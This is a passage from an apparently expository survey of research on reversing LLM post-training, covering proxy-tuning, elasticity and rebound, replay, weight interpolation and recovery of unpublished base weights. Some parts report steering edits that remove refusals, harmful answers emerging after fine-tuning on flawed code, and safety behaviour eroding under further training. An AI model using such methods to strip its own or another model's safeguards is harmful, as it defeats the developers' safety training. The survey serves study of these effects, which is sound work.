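A higher temperature increases variety, but Yun and colleagues found that it helped much less with the chat template than without it. Matching the overall amount of variety does not match the distribution either. Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling cutoffs until base and RLHF models used a similar variety of short phrases, then drew 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. The most common ten-word sequence for a prompt still appeared in an average of 60% of the RLHF model's replies. About a quarter of the replies shared a 25-word sequence, roughly a sentence, and the variety was in the text between these shared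 passages.

### Combining the probabilities of two models

Someone who has a small base model and its post-trained version can measure how post-training changed each token's probability and apply the same change to a larger model:

p(v) ∝ p_large base(v) × p_small post(v) / p_small base(v)

Developers can apply the change that fine-tuning makes in a small model to a large base model during decoding. They usually add the small tuned model's logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, to the large model's logits and subtract the small untuned model's logits. Before normalization, this multiplies the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small tuned model's probabilities to the untuned model's. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) calls the method emulated fine-tuning, and *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) calls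 it proxy-tuning. By the formula for reward with a KL penalty, the ratio acts as a reward for the large model.

The method normally requires models that share a token vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that restriction by making every model predict bytes. It applied the post-training of OLMo 2 1B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the post-trained OLMo model.

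The same arithmetic could in principle be reversed to estimate a large base model that nobody has released. The earlier question about the capital of France can serve as an example, with invented probabilities for the first token of the answer.

| Model | "The" | "Paris" | Odds of "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Small post-trained | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Large base | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
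| Large post-trained | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

Post-training multiplied the small model's odds by 6. Multiplying the large base model's odds by 6 gives odds of 6, or probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14, close to the large post-trained model's 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing the large post-trained model's odds by 6 to estimate the base model gives odds of 1.5, or probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The true base probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, so the estimate is wrong, but the divergence from the base model has dropped from 0.51 nats to 0.02. The recovery would be exact if post-training had multiplied both models' odds by the same factor.

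This could be useful for a model such as Qwen 3 32B, which has no public base version although smaller Qwen 3 models do. It depends on the developer having trained the different sizes similarly. It also involves dividing by very small numbers. If the small base model gives a token one chance in a thousand and its post-trained version one in a billion, the calculation multiplies that token's probability in the large model by a million before rescaling. The three works above use the arithmetic to add post-training, not to remove it, so the quality of such an estimate is an open question.

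Software can switch between the base and post-trained versions of a model when both are available. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, first measured the strengths of each version of Llama-3-8B. Ten replies from the base model fell into 8.13 groups of different meaning on average, compared with 2.58 for the post-trained model, but a reward model scored the base replies at 1.28 and the post-trained ones at 7.62.

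Wang and colleagues' best method adds variety by choosing a model for every word. The post-trained model supplies punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the base model writes the next word if its most likely token has a probability below some threshold, and the post-trained model writes it otherwise. Fei and colleagues' nudging, which aims to improve quality, does the opposite and uses the post-trained model when the base model is unsure. Both rules make sense because the choice of model matters most at uncertain positions.

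Each method's score is the area under its curve of variety against quality, averaged over many measures. Switching scored 0.403, nudging 0.261, and the post-trained model alone, sampled at various temperatures, 0.186. Four expert judges also compared switching with the post-trained model at settings where the automatic quality scores were nearly equal. They found the switched replies more varied in 79.0% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 63.9% on another, and rated their quality higher on both sets.

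The added variety seems to come from the base model. On one of the test sets, switching between two post-trained models scored 0.014, compared with 0.474 for the base and post-trained pair. Switching at random produced many different words but much less variety of meaning. However, at settings that favour variety, one of the models often ends the reply too early.

Switching between the base and post-trained models gives a user more varied replies of good quality, which for many purposes is better than having the base model back. It works less well as a way to reverse post-training, because the output follows neither model's distribution and the method requires the base model that a reversal would be trying to recover.

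## Further training: does the model return to its base distribution?

Post-trained behaviour often fades when a model is trained further on new data. One theory is that the model tends to return to its base distribution. A simpler explanation is that it moves towards its latest training data and sometimes passes close to the base distribution on the way. The evidence mostly favours the simpler explanation, so whether further training reverses post-training depends heavily on the new data.

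### The elasticity claim

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call a model's pull toward its pretrained distribution *elasticity* and divide it into two parts. *Resistance* is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution. *Rebound* is the tendency of a post-trained model to return to that distribution, and to do so faster the further post-training moved it. Formally, a model is elastic if some simple procedure, using far less data than post-training did, brings it within a fixed distance of its original distribution.

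Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. The average number of bits per token is the next-token loss in different units, so training on several datasets amounts to compressing them all with one code. A model of limited size can't compress everything well, and they argue that it will compress the largest dataset best.

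The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller D₂ (post-training) and a still smaller D₃ (the new fine-tuning data). For the first two, γ₁ and γ₂ are normalized compression rates, and the paper treats a higher rate as a worse fit. With k = |D₁|/|D₂| very large and l = |D₃|/|D₂| very small, the theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with both derivatives positive

Training on new data worsens the model's fit to both older datasets, and the fit to the post-training data worsens about k times as fast as the fit to the other. For OLMo 2 32B, k would be roughly 2,900. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a soft spring further than a stiff one.

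The proof assumes a vocabulary of two tokens, unrelated datasets, and text probabilities that follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution in every dataset. It also assumes that the model learns all three datasets together. This last assumption seems a more serious problem than the Pareto assumption, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation. In practice, developers train on one dataset after another, and the loss in the last stage is computed only on the last dataset. The size of the pretraining data therefore affects this stage only through the weights that pretraining produced.

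The theorem also has a problem with its signs. Let L₁ and L₂ be the model's average losses on D₁ and D₂. A model that fits the two together as well as possible has already minimized |D₁|L₁ + |D₂|L₂, so a very small amount of new data leaves that sum unchanged to first order, which gives

ΔL₂ = −k ΔL₁

The fit to the smaller dataset changes k times as much, but the two fits change in opposite directions. The proof gets two positive signs because it drops a term as large as its result for D₁. The fit to the post-training data worsens if D₃ resembles pretraining text and improves if D₃ resembles post-training text. With the signs corrected, the argument no longer predicts that every kind of fine-tuning returns the model to its base distribution.

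### Testing resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested for resistance by fine-tuning base models on an SFT dataset and saving a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' replies to new prompts, and earlier checkpoints on later ones' replies. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's replies gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, covering three models and three datasets, although the smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with replies, the loss was 0.1589 when the second checkpoint was trained on the first's replies and 0.2018 when the first was trained on the second's.

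The result is consistent, but training loss is a poor measure of how far a model has to move. The initial loss on a set of replies equals the entropy of the distribution they came from plus that distribution's divergence from the model, and training in each direction used different replies. If the earlier checkpoint's replies were more predictable, training back toward it would give a lower loss even if the model had just as far to move. The model was also always trained toward another fine-tuned checkpoint, never toward the base model.

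Ji and colleagues tested for rebound by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They gave the models the first few tokens of a review and measured the share of continuations that a classifier labelled positive. For models trained on a larger number of positive reviews, this share started higher, dropped faster and ended lower. The drop was steep at first and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as rebound followed by resistance near the pretrained distribution.

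The initial drop was steeper in larger models when Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters were compared. It was also steeper in checkpoints of the small open model TinyLlama that were pretrained on more data. The same pattern appeared when the second stage used DPO, and when the models were trained on negative reviews before positive ones.

These results can be explained without a pull towards the base model. Negative reviews are not a sample of pretraining data, and a model moving from mostly positive to mostly negative text has to pass the base model's score. A model that starts with a higher score also has further to fall. Its lower final score is harder to explain by elasticity, since a pull towards one base distribution should bring all the models to about the same score. Perhaps training on 10,000 positive reviews taught the model enough about writing reviews that it needed fewer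 examples to learn to write negative ones. Larger and better-trained models tend to learn any new data from fewer examples, which would explain the effects of size and pretraining. A curve also levels off as a model approaches the distribution of its new training data, whether or not that distribution is close to the base model's.

### Movement towards the new data

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for rebound that makes this easier to see. Take replies of a single token, and let s be the probability that the model's reply has some trait, such as a positive tone. Let a be the model's distribution over replies with the trait, b its distribution over replies without it, and p the distribution of the new training data. In the simplest version, where training on one reply does not affect the scores of others, a small step of SFT changes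 s in proportion to

s(1 − s) [Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ − s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵢ²]

The first sum is the pull of the new data, which the paper calls the driving force. The other two terms are the rebound force, which pushes the trait down when it is common and up when it is rare, and pushes harder if the model concentrates its probability on a few replies. Neither term refers to pretraining. The formula also expresses the simpler explanation, because the whole bracket equals Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)(pᵢ − qᵢ), where q is the model's current distribution. The step is therefore large when the model is far from the new data and zero when it matches them.

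Their experiments found fast reversals in both directions. Models that had learned harmful behaviour from one dataset lost most of it within a few steps of training on harmless data. The behaviour also weakened when the second stage used general instruction data unrelated to it. However, the models had trained on the same instruction data in a warm-up before the first stage, so they were again moving towards their current training data, and the result does not show that models revert without opposing data.

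Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model recovers its old probabilities when its behaviour returns to its starting level. They trained Gemma 2 2B on positive film reviews, then on negative ones until its tone matched the starting level. The base model gave the positive training reviews an average log-probability of −3.000 per token. After 128 steps of positive training followed by the reversal, the average was −2.893, and after 1,024 steps and the reversal it was −2.874. The negative reviews probably caused part of this gap, because they also teach a model to write film reviews. Even so, the model had recovered the base model's average tone but not its distribution. Models that had more positive training in the first stage also relearned the positive tone faster.

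A study of edited models separates the two explanations better. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, changed the weights of five post-trained models directly and then fine-tuned them. One edit made replies shorter. The researchers found a direction d in the models' activations that separated prompts asking for brief answers from prompts asking for long ones, and strengthened it in the matrices W that write to those activations:

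W′ = W + a d dᵀW

Here d has length one and a sets the strength of the edit. A second edit made the models refuse less often. If larger datasets override smaller ones, almost any fine-tuning should remove these edits, because they used no training data.

| Average over five models | Before the edit | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests refused | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
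| Length of brief replies, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Behaviour generally came back where the training data encouraged it. Refusals returned under SFT, where they made up about 0.1% of the data, but hardly at all under RLHF, where the data contained no written refusals and the reward model only scored harmful replies low. Replies mostly stayed short under both, and neither dataset contained much to discourage brevity. Under SFT, three models kept the whole brevity effect, but Qwen3-14B lost most of it and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it. Glass and colleagues warn against treating the contrast as one between SFT and RLHF, because the two runs used different data and settings.

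Fine-tuning restored the models' old behaviour without restoring their weights. If E is the edit and U is the change that fine-tuning made, the share of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is −⟨U, E⟩/‖E‖², where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The largest share in any run was 0.79%. The models regained the behaviour in some other way, which the study does not identify. They also returned to the behaviour of an assistant rather than that of a base model.

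The best evidence for elasticity comes from measurements of KL divergence. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned post-trained models on 3,000 harmless instruction examples, chosen by how much each would change the model's weights. After training on examples with moderate effects, Llama 3.1 8B had a KL divergence of 0.06 from its post-trained version and 0.68 from its base model. After training on the examples with the largest effects, the figures were 0.14 and 0.51. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern. Bach and colleagues also report that further training can weaken safety behaviour, even when the data is harmless.

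So ordinary fine-tuning can bring a model's probabilities closer to the base model's. But these figures compare fine-tuned models with one another, so they don't show how much of the original gap closed. The Llama model was also still much closer to its post-trained version than to its base. The examples that required the largest changes were mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification, where the post-trained model would have written at length. Learning to give short answers may bring a model closer to its base simply because the base model had never learned to elaborate.

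### Continued pretraining on ordinary documents

If the new data are ordinary documents, the two explanations predict much the same result. A model that trains on web pages will move towards the distribution of web pages, which the base model also approximates. Researchers can therefore use such documents to try to reverse post-training, whether or not elasticity is real. Xu and colleagues did this with educational web pages and restored much of the human-likeness that detectors test for. The low-rank attempt on gpt-oss-20b also used ordinary documents.

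Most research on continued pretraining starts from base models, because developers use continued pretraining to specialize a model before post-training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained further on large collections of code or mathematics. They counted the questions a model answered correctly before the extra training but wrongly after it, and subtracted the number that lucky guesses would produce. The losses were low to moderate (moderate meant 10% to 20% of questions) and slightly smaller in larger models.

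Harmon and colleagues read the specialized models' wrong answers and found that these models followed instructions less faithfully. A coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then add some code. This is a shift towards code rather than web text in general. Further training would recover a particular base model's distribution only if the new documents resembled its original pretraining mix, which few companies publish.

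Harmon and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists one study that started from assistant models, by Li and Lee in 2024. The study found that continued pretraining degraded the models' abilities and alignment and changed how they wrote. These findings are to be expected, but they do not establish that the models moved closer to their base versions.

A post-trained model may also need to change less to match its base model on ordinary documents than in a chat. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still writes text like its pretraining data when given only the special token that marks the start of a text. So outside the chat template, the model keeps some of the base model's way of writing without any further training.

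### How replay holds a model in place

Developers who fine-tune a model usually want to keep its earlier behaviour, and the standard method is *replay*, which mixes earlier data into the new training. In *EvoLM* (2025), training a 1B base model on up to 50 billion tokens of specialized text gradually reduced its scores on general tasks, and mixing in a small amount of the original pretraining data limited the decline. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general pretraining data prevented forgetting and also helped models learn the new task from less data.

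For post-trained models, assistant text is the useful data to replay. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three assistants of about 4B parameters on 9,600 questions with short factual answers, taken from biomedical or engineering texts. These answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with 340 for the models' usual replies. After fine-tuning, the median reply to prompts from IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, shrank from 190 words to 20, and accuracy fell by 45 points. When asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model replied with a single sentence that began with a capital. Scores on MMLU, calculated from the probabilities of the answer options, barely changed.

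The simplest explanation for the short answers is that the models had copied the length of their new training data. The base Llama 2 model in Lake and colleagues' study also wrote short answers, but similar length alone is not enough to show a return to the base model.

To prevent the damage, the researchers had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions once, and added a second term to the loss:

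loss on the new answers + 0.25 · D(p₀‖p)

Here p₀ is the original model, p is the model being trained, and the divergence is averaged over positions in the saved replies. They also tried applying the second term to other text, or replacing it with ordinary next-token training.

| What the model replayed | Change on IFEval, in points | Average loss on five benchmarks, in points | Reply length relative to the original |
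|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 | 0.11 |
| The new factual answers, with the divergence term | −43.3 | 20.6 | 0.19 |
| Text the model wrote from a start token, with the divergence term | −14.2 | 9.2 | 0.62 |
| Another source's answers to general instructions | −7.4 | 7.5 | 0.74 |
| Its own answers to them, as ordinary training text | −4.0 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Its own answers to them, with the divergence term | −2.6 | 2.4 | 0.85 |

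All six versions learned the new facts about equally well. The divergence term, like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, directly constrains the model's output only on the text it covers. Text generated from a start token lies outside the chat template, which probably explains why replaying it protected the assistant's behaviour less well. By the same reasoning, base-style data should restore the base distribution more reliably on documents than in a chat. Shi and colleagues tested only small models and short training runs, and did not measure how close any of the models came to its base model.

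Replaying a small amount of earlier training data may be enough to preserve post-trained behaviour during further training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models that had trained repeatedly on the same reasoning solutions lost 13.1 points more accuracy during later instruction tuning than a model that had seen each solution once. The difference fell to 1.1 points when the models' earlier training texts made up 6.25% of each batch.

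The same method can restore a damaged assistant. Fine-tuning a model on another model's chat replies can badly reduce its performance on hard mathematics, even when the other model is stronger. Researchers traced much of the loss in several Qwen and Llama models to the unfamiliar reasoning style the models had picked up. When the researchers tied the other model's style to a label in the prompt, mathematics performance fell only when the prompt included that label.

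A small amount of training on ordinary chat replies, which the model had written before the fine-tuning damaged it, usually restored most of its performance. These replies were not chosen to teach mathematics, so the mathematical ability must have survived in the weights. The recovery was less complete in a 70B Llama model when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA update. The models returned to a post-trained style because the data came from a post-trained model. The same method would work for recovering a base model, but it would require samples from the original base model or a good substitute.

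### Apparent reversion after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that assistants fine-tuned on code with security flaws could start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that this behaviour came from the base model and returned as the narrow training eroded the effects of post-training.

He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the post-trained model, and the post-trained model after fine-tuning on the flawed code. The base and fine-tuned models gave a sample harmful reply similar probabilities, both far above the post-trained model's. He then measured the total log-probability each model gave to replies from nine datasets, and each model's average entropy per token. Four of the datasets show the pattern.

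| Replies | Log-probability: post-trained | Base | Narrowly tuned | Entropy: post-trained | Base | Narrowly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks (Code Alpaca) | −91.1 | −57.8 | −39.3 | 0.74 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 | 1.14 | 2.19 | 1.40 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 | 1.11 | 1.98 | 1.38 |
| Offensive replies (Toxic QA) | −711.7 | −626.8 | −635.6 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

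On eight of the nine datasets, the narrowly tuned model gave the replies a higher probability than the base model did, so it had moved past the base model on this measure. On every dataset, its entropy moved only 25% to 44% of the way from the post-trained model's value to the base model's. A model that had returned to its base distribution would match the base model on both measures.

Even an exact match in the probability of one reply would be weak evidence that a model has returned to its base distribution, because two distributions can agree on one reply and differ on the rest. In an invented example, a base model gives three replies probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and its post-trained version gives them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Further training then changes these to 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55. The first reply is back to its old probability, but the KL divergence from the base model has only fallen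 from 0.56 to 0.45 nats.

Giordani notes that the pattern was also much the same for harmless and harmful replies. This suggests a general change in how the model predicts text it did not write. The post-trained model gave low probabilities to replies from almost every other source, and training it on replies from one such source may have weakened this tendency, regardless of their content.

Giordani's measurements inside the models have a similar limitation. He took the average difference between the post-trained and base models' activations at each layer and projected the activations of all three models onto that direction. The narrowly tuned model stayed close to the post-trained one in the early layers, then moved towards the base model from about layer 30. This is evidence that the training undid some of what post-training had done. But a projection onto one direction ignores movement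 in every other direction, so it can't show whether the model went back towards the base or went somewhere new and lost some of its post-training in the process.

There is no comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same amount of secure code, which Betley and colleagues had found did not lead to harmful answers. If such a model also gave these nine datasets probabilities near or above the base model's, those probabilities would not explain why the other model gave harmful answers. Testing whether a model returns to its base distribution would also require measuring each tuned model's KL divergence from the base model.

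## Comparing the weights and moving them back

When a model's base and post-trained weights are both public, one set can be subtracted from the other. The difference is usually only a few percent of the weights' size, and adding part of it to the base model gives a working model between the two. When the base weights are unpublished, researchers have recovered them only from several LoRA fine-tunes of the same base. The method doesn't work on a single model whose developer changed all the weights in post-training.

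### How close the weights are

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measure the gap between base weights W_B and post-trained weights W_P as

σ = Σ|W_B − W_P| / (Σ|W_B| + Σ|W_P|)

where the sums run over all matching entries. The measure is 0 for identical weights and can be at most 1. It averages 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B and is below 0.05 for every pair they tested, with smaller gaps in larger models. Because the denominator counts both models, 0.016 means that weights changed by about 3.2% of their typical size. Two unrelated matrices whose weights follow the same bell curve would have a σ of about 0.71.

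The weights of a base model and its post-trained version are close enough that a change learned by one often works in the other. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 2,000 examples and added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained versions. This raised Qwen3-4B's average benchmark score from 68.0 to 69.4, whereas fine-tuning the post-trained model directly lowered it to 65.7. The transfer also beat direct fine-tuning in most of the other models.

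Researchers disagree about how many weights change during post-training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SFT leaves only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 86.0% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model for over 8,000 steps. But *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found only about 2% of weights unchanged in every post-trained variant of Qwen3-14B it examined, including one trained with reinforcement learning. Differences in number format and in the threshold for counting a weight as changed may explain part of the conflict, since 16-bit storage can round away very small changes.

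### Why a small change can matter so much

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit in a network multiplies each of 4,096 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Every input is +1 or −1, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the inputs, most terms cancel and the sum is typically about √4,096 × 0.01 = 0.64 in size.

Changing every weight by 0.00032 gives a σ of 0.016. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel too, and the sum moves by about 0.02. If each change has the same sign as its input, the changes all add up, and the sum moves by 4,096 × 0.00032 = 1.31, or twice its original size.

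Training tends to produce changes of the second kind, because it adjusts weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the training inputs. On unrelated inputs, the effects of these changes would mostly cancel out. This may help explain why post-training affects a model's output much more in a chat than on web pages.

Measured updates are also far from random. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the DPO update in Tülu 3 8B had an average rank of 99.8% of the maximum, so no small LoRA update could cancel it exactly. But rank counts every direction, however weak. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) uses stable rank, which gives weak directions little weight. Even with its strongest direction removed, a DPO update to a Qwen model had a stable rank of 0.088 on the paper's scale, compared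 with 0.440 for random noise. Most of the change therefore lies along relatively few directions, and a low-rank update might undo much of it.

The same paper shows that the size of an update is a poor guide to what a model learned. In a control run, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random half of the DPO pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. The resulting model told preferred from rejected replies in new pairs with 51% accuracy, compared with 65% and 74% in two ordinary runs. All three updates were the same size, though, and the control's was almost as concentrated as the others. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that weight distance predicts forgetting less well than KL divergence does.

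Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, looked for the part of the update that matters. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components, each mapping an input pattern to an output pattern with a certain strength. Across 12 sequences of post-training, the strengths hardly changed (the cosine similarity before and after was always above 0.9999). They then removed the part of each update that changed the strengths and kept the part that connected inputs to outputs in new ways. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had clearly helped, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks stayed within 4.3 points of its score with the full update.

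The exception was a 1.5B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points. It often got stuck reconsidering its answer, writing "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46. The other results are less surprising than they seem, because the strengths are a tiny part of what an update can change. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,096 strengths and almost 16.8 million possible connections between different routes. The tests also covered only mathematics, so they don't show which part of an update produces an assistant's style.

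### Comparing activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. If post-training replaced the features a model uses, a dictionary learned from the base model should work badly on the post-trained one.

Autoencoders trained on the base model transferred well to the post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Researchers replaced the activations at a middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted text. In the post-trained Mistral model, the autoencoder trained on the base model did almost as well as one trained on the post-trained model. The transfer failed in Gemma v1 2B, whose base and post-trained weights are unusually far apart. It also failed for under 1% of activations, mostly at special tokens and line breaks, which the researchers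 left out of the main tests.

This is good evidence that the two models represent text in similar ways, but most of the tests used ordinary documents without a chat template. Models that share a dictionary can still have different output distributions, because the post-trained model can use the same features at different times or strengths.

Narrow fine-tuning leaves much more obvious traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for a single purpose, such as asserting false claims about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words concerned the subject of the fine-tuning.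 Adding the average difference to the model's activations made the model write text much like its fine-tuning data.

An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, using at most five test prompts. Without the results, an agent that could send 50 prompts identified it for only 39%. The traces remained readable even when the models were compared with the base model, so a little narrow training at the end could be detected despite all the post-training before it.

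Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by making text about baking more likely in every context. Adding one pretraining document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and adding two for every training document mostly removed them. In Llama 3.2 1B, one for every ten was enough to reduce the traces to the level of an untuned model, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

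Broad assistant-style training left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against using narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for chat training. The warning also applies to evidence about reversal. Giordani's model had just been fine-tuned on flawed code, so a shift in its average activations may partly reflect that narrow data.

### Mixing the two sets of weights

Interpolation produces a model at any chosen point between the base and post-trained weights:

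W_λ = W_B + λ(W_P − W_B)

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the post-trained one. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested values of λ in steps of one eighth on 18 models, a method they call partial adaptation. Their main benchmark combined 21 datasets for tasks such as classifying text and extracting answers from it. Each prompt contained a few worked examples, a format that suits base models. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares replies to open-ended requests with those of a GPT-4 model.

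| Model | Base | Post-trained | Best mix | Best λ | Change in AlpacaEval win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 6/8 | −1.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 4/8 | −10.0 |

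The last column compares the best mix with the post-trained model. For all 18 models, the best score on the example-based tasks came at a λ below 1, often between 0.5 and 0.6. In 17 of them, a mix beat both the base and post-trained models. The exception was Mixtral 8x22B, whose base model did best. The gains are modest, at most 2.5 points, and slightly inflated because İrsoy and colleagues chose λ on the same benchmark they used to measure the gains.

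The loss in instruction following can be large, but it depends on λ. With λ at 0.625 instead of 0.25, Llama 2 70B kept its AlpacaEval win rate within 1% of the post-trained model's and still improved its score on the example-based tasks by 5.9%. For several large models, the last part of the move from base to post-trained weights seems to add little to instruction following.

Moving the weights part of the way back also restores some calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, mostly along an arc instead of a straight line. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error of 0.198. Moving its weights a tenth of the way back to the base model (λ = 0.9) reduced the error to 0.074, while accuracy stayed about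 the same (51.0%, compared with 50.7%). This small step removed more than half of the error, so the output does not change in proportion to the weights.

A mix can also outperform both its parents. On a benchmark that tests how well models predict the distribution of people's answers, Hu and colleagues' best mix scored 20.4, while its base and post-trained parents scored 7.7 and 18.2. But toxicity rose as the weights moved towards the base model.

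The amount of reversal can differ between layers. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, restored the base weights in one continuous block of layers and left the rest post-trained. To choose the block, they asked the model for random digits and letters within a given range and looked for blocks where restoring the base weights raised the entropy of the valid answers without making invalid ones much more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, they selected six layers near the middle.

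| Method, averaged over three models | Change in variety of creative writing | Change in judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights in selected layers | +42.5% | −2.1% |
| One λ for the whole model | +27.3% | −6.0% |

Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network had little effect on variety, so the loss of variety seems to depend more on some layers than others. The tests covered only models of 7B to 9B parameters. Instead of selecting layers, *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) keeps only the strongest directions in the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version, to repair damaged abilities while preserving what the model learned from fine-tuning.

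These methods scale a known shift, W_P − W_B, so they all need the base weights. Setting λ to 0 recovers the base model exactly, but this only returns weights the user already has. If the base weights are unpublished, the shift is unknown and these methods can't reduce it.

### Recovering weights nobody has published

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that exact recovery is sometimes possible without the base model. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, needs several models that developers made from the same base with LoRA. Each published matrix is then

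W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where Mᵢ has rank at most r

The shared matrix W and the updates Mᵢ are all unknown, but having several models helps. Suppose, for example, that a matrix has three rows and each of three fine-tunes changed only one row, which is a simple kind of rank-1 update.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Shared base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | **9, 9** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Second row | 3, 4 | **0, 7** | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
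| Third row | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | **8, 1** | 5, 6 |

For each row, at least two of the three models agree. The last column shows the only base matrix that differs from each model by at most one row. From Model 1 alone, nobody could tell which row had changed or what it had contained before.

Real LoRA updates usually change every row, so a majority vote will not work. Spectral DeTuning instead uses the average of the published matrices as its first guess for W. It subtracts the guess from each matrix and keeps the r strongest directions of what remains as an estimate of that model's update. It then subtracts these estimates from the published matrices, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats. The method works better if it starts with a low rank and raises it gradually. It needs no text or training data, and it processes each layer separately.

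Horwitz and colleagues tested their method on versions of Mistral-7B fine-tuned with LoRA, using 12 models for SFT and 8 for DPO. They took the base-10 logarithm of each layer's mean squared error and averaged the results over layers, so a drop of one means a tenfold smaller error.

| Estimate of the original weights | SFT models | DPO models |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | −8.7 | −9.9 |
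| Average of the fine-tuned models | −9.3 | −10.8 |
| Spectral DeTuning | −16.5 | −22.1 |

The typical squared error fell by nearly 8 orders of magnitude for SFT and 12 for DPO. This is recovery of the weights themselves, and the recovered models' replies also closely matched those of the original model.

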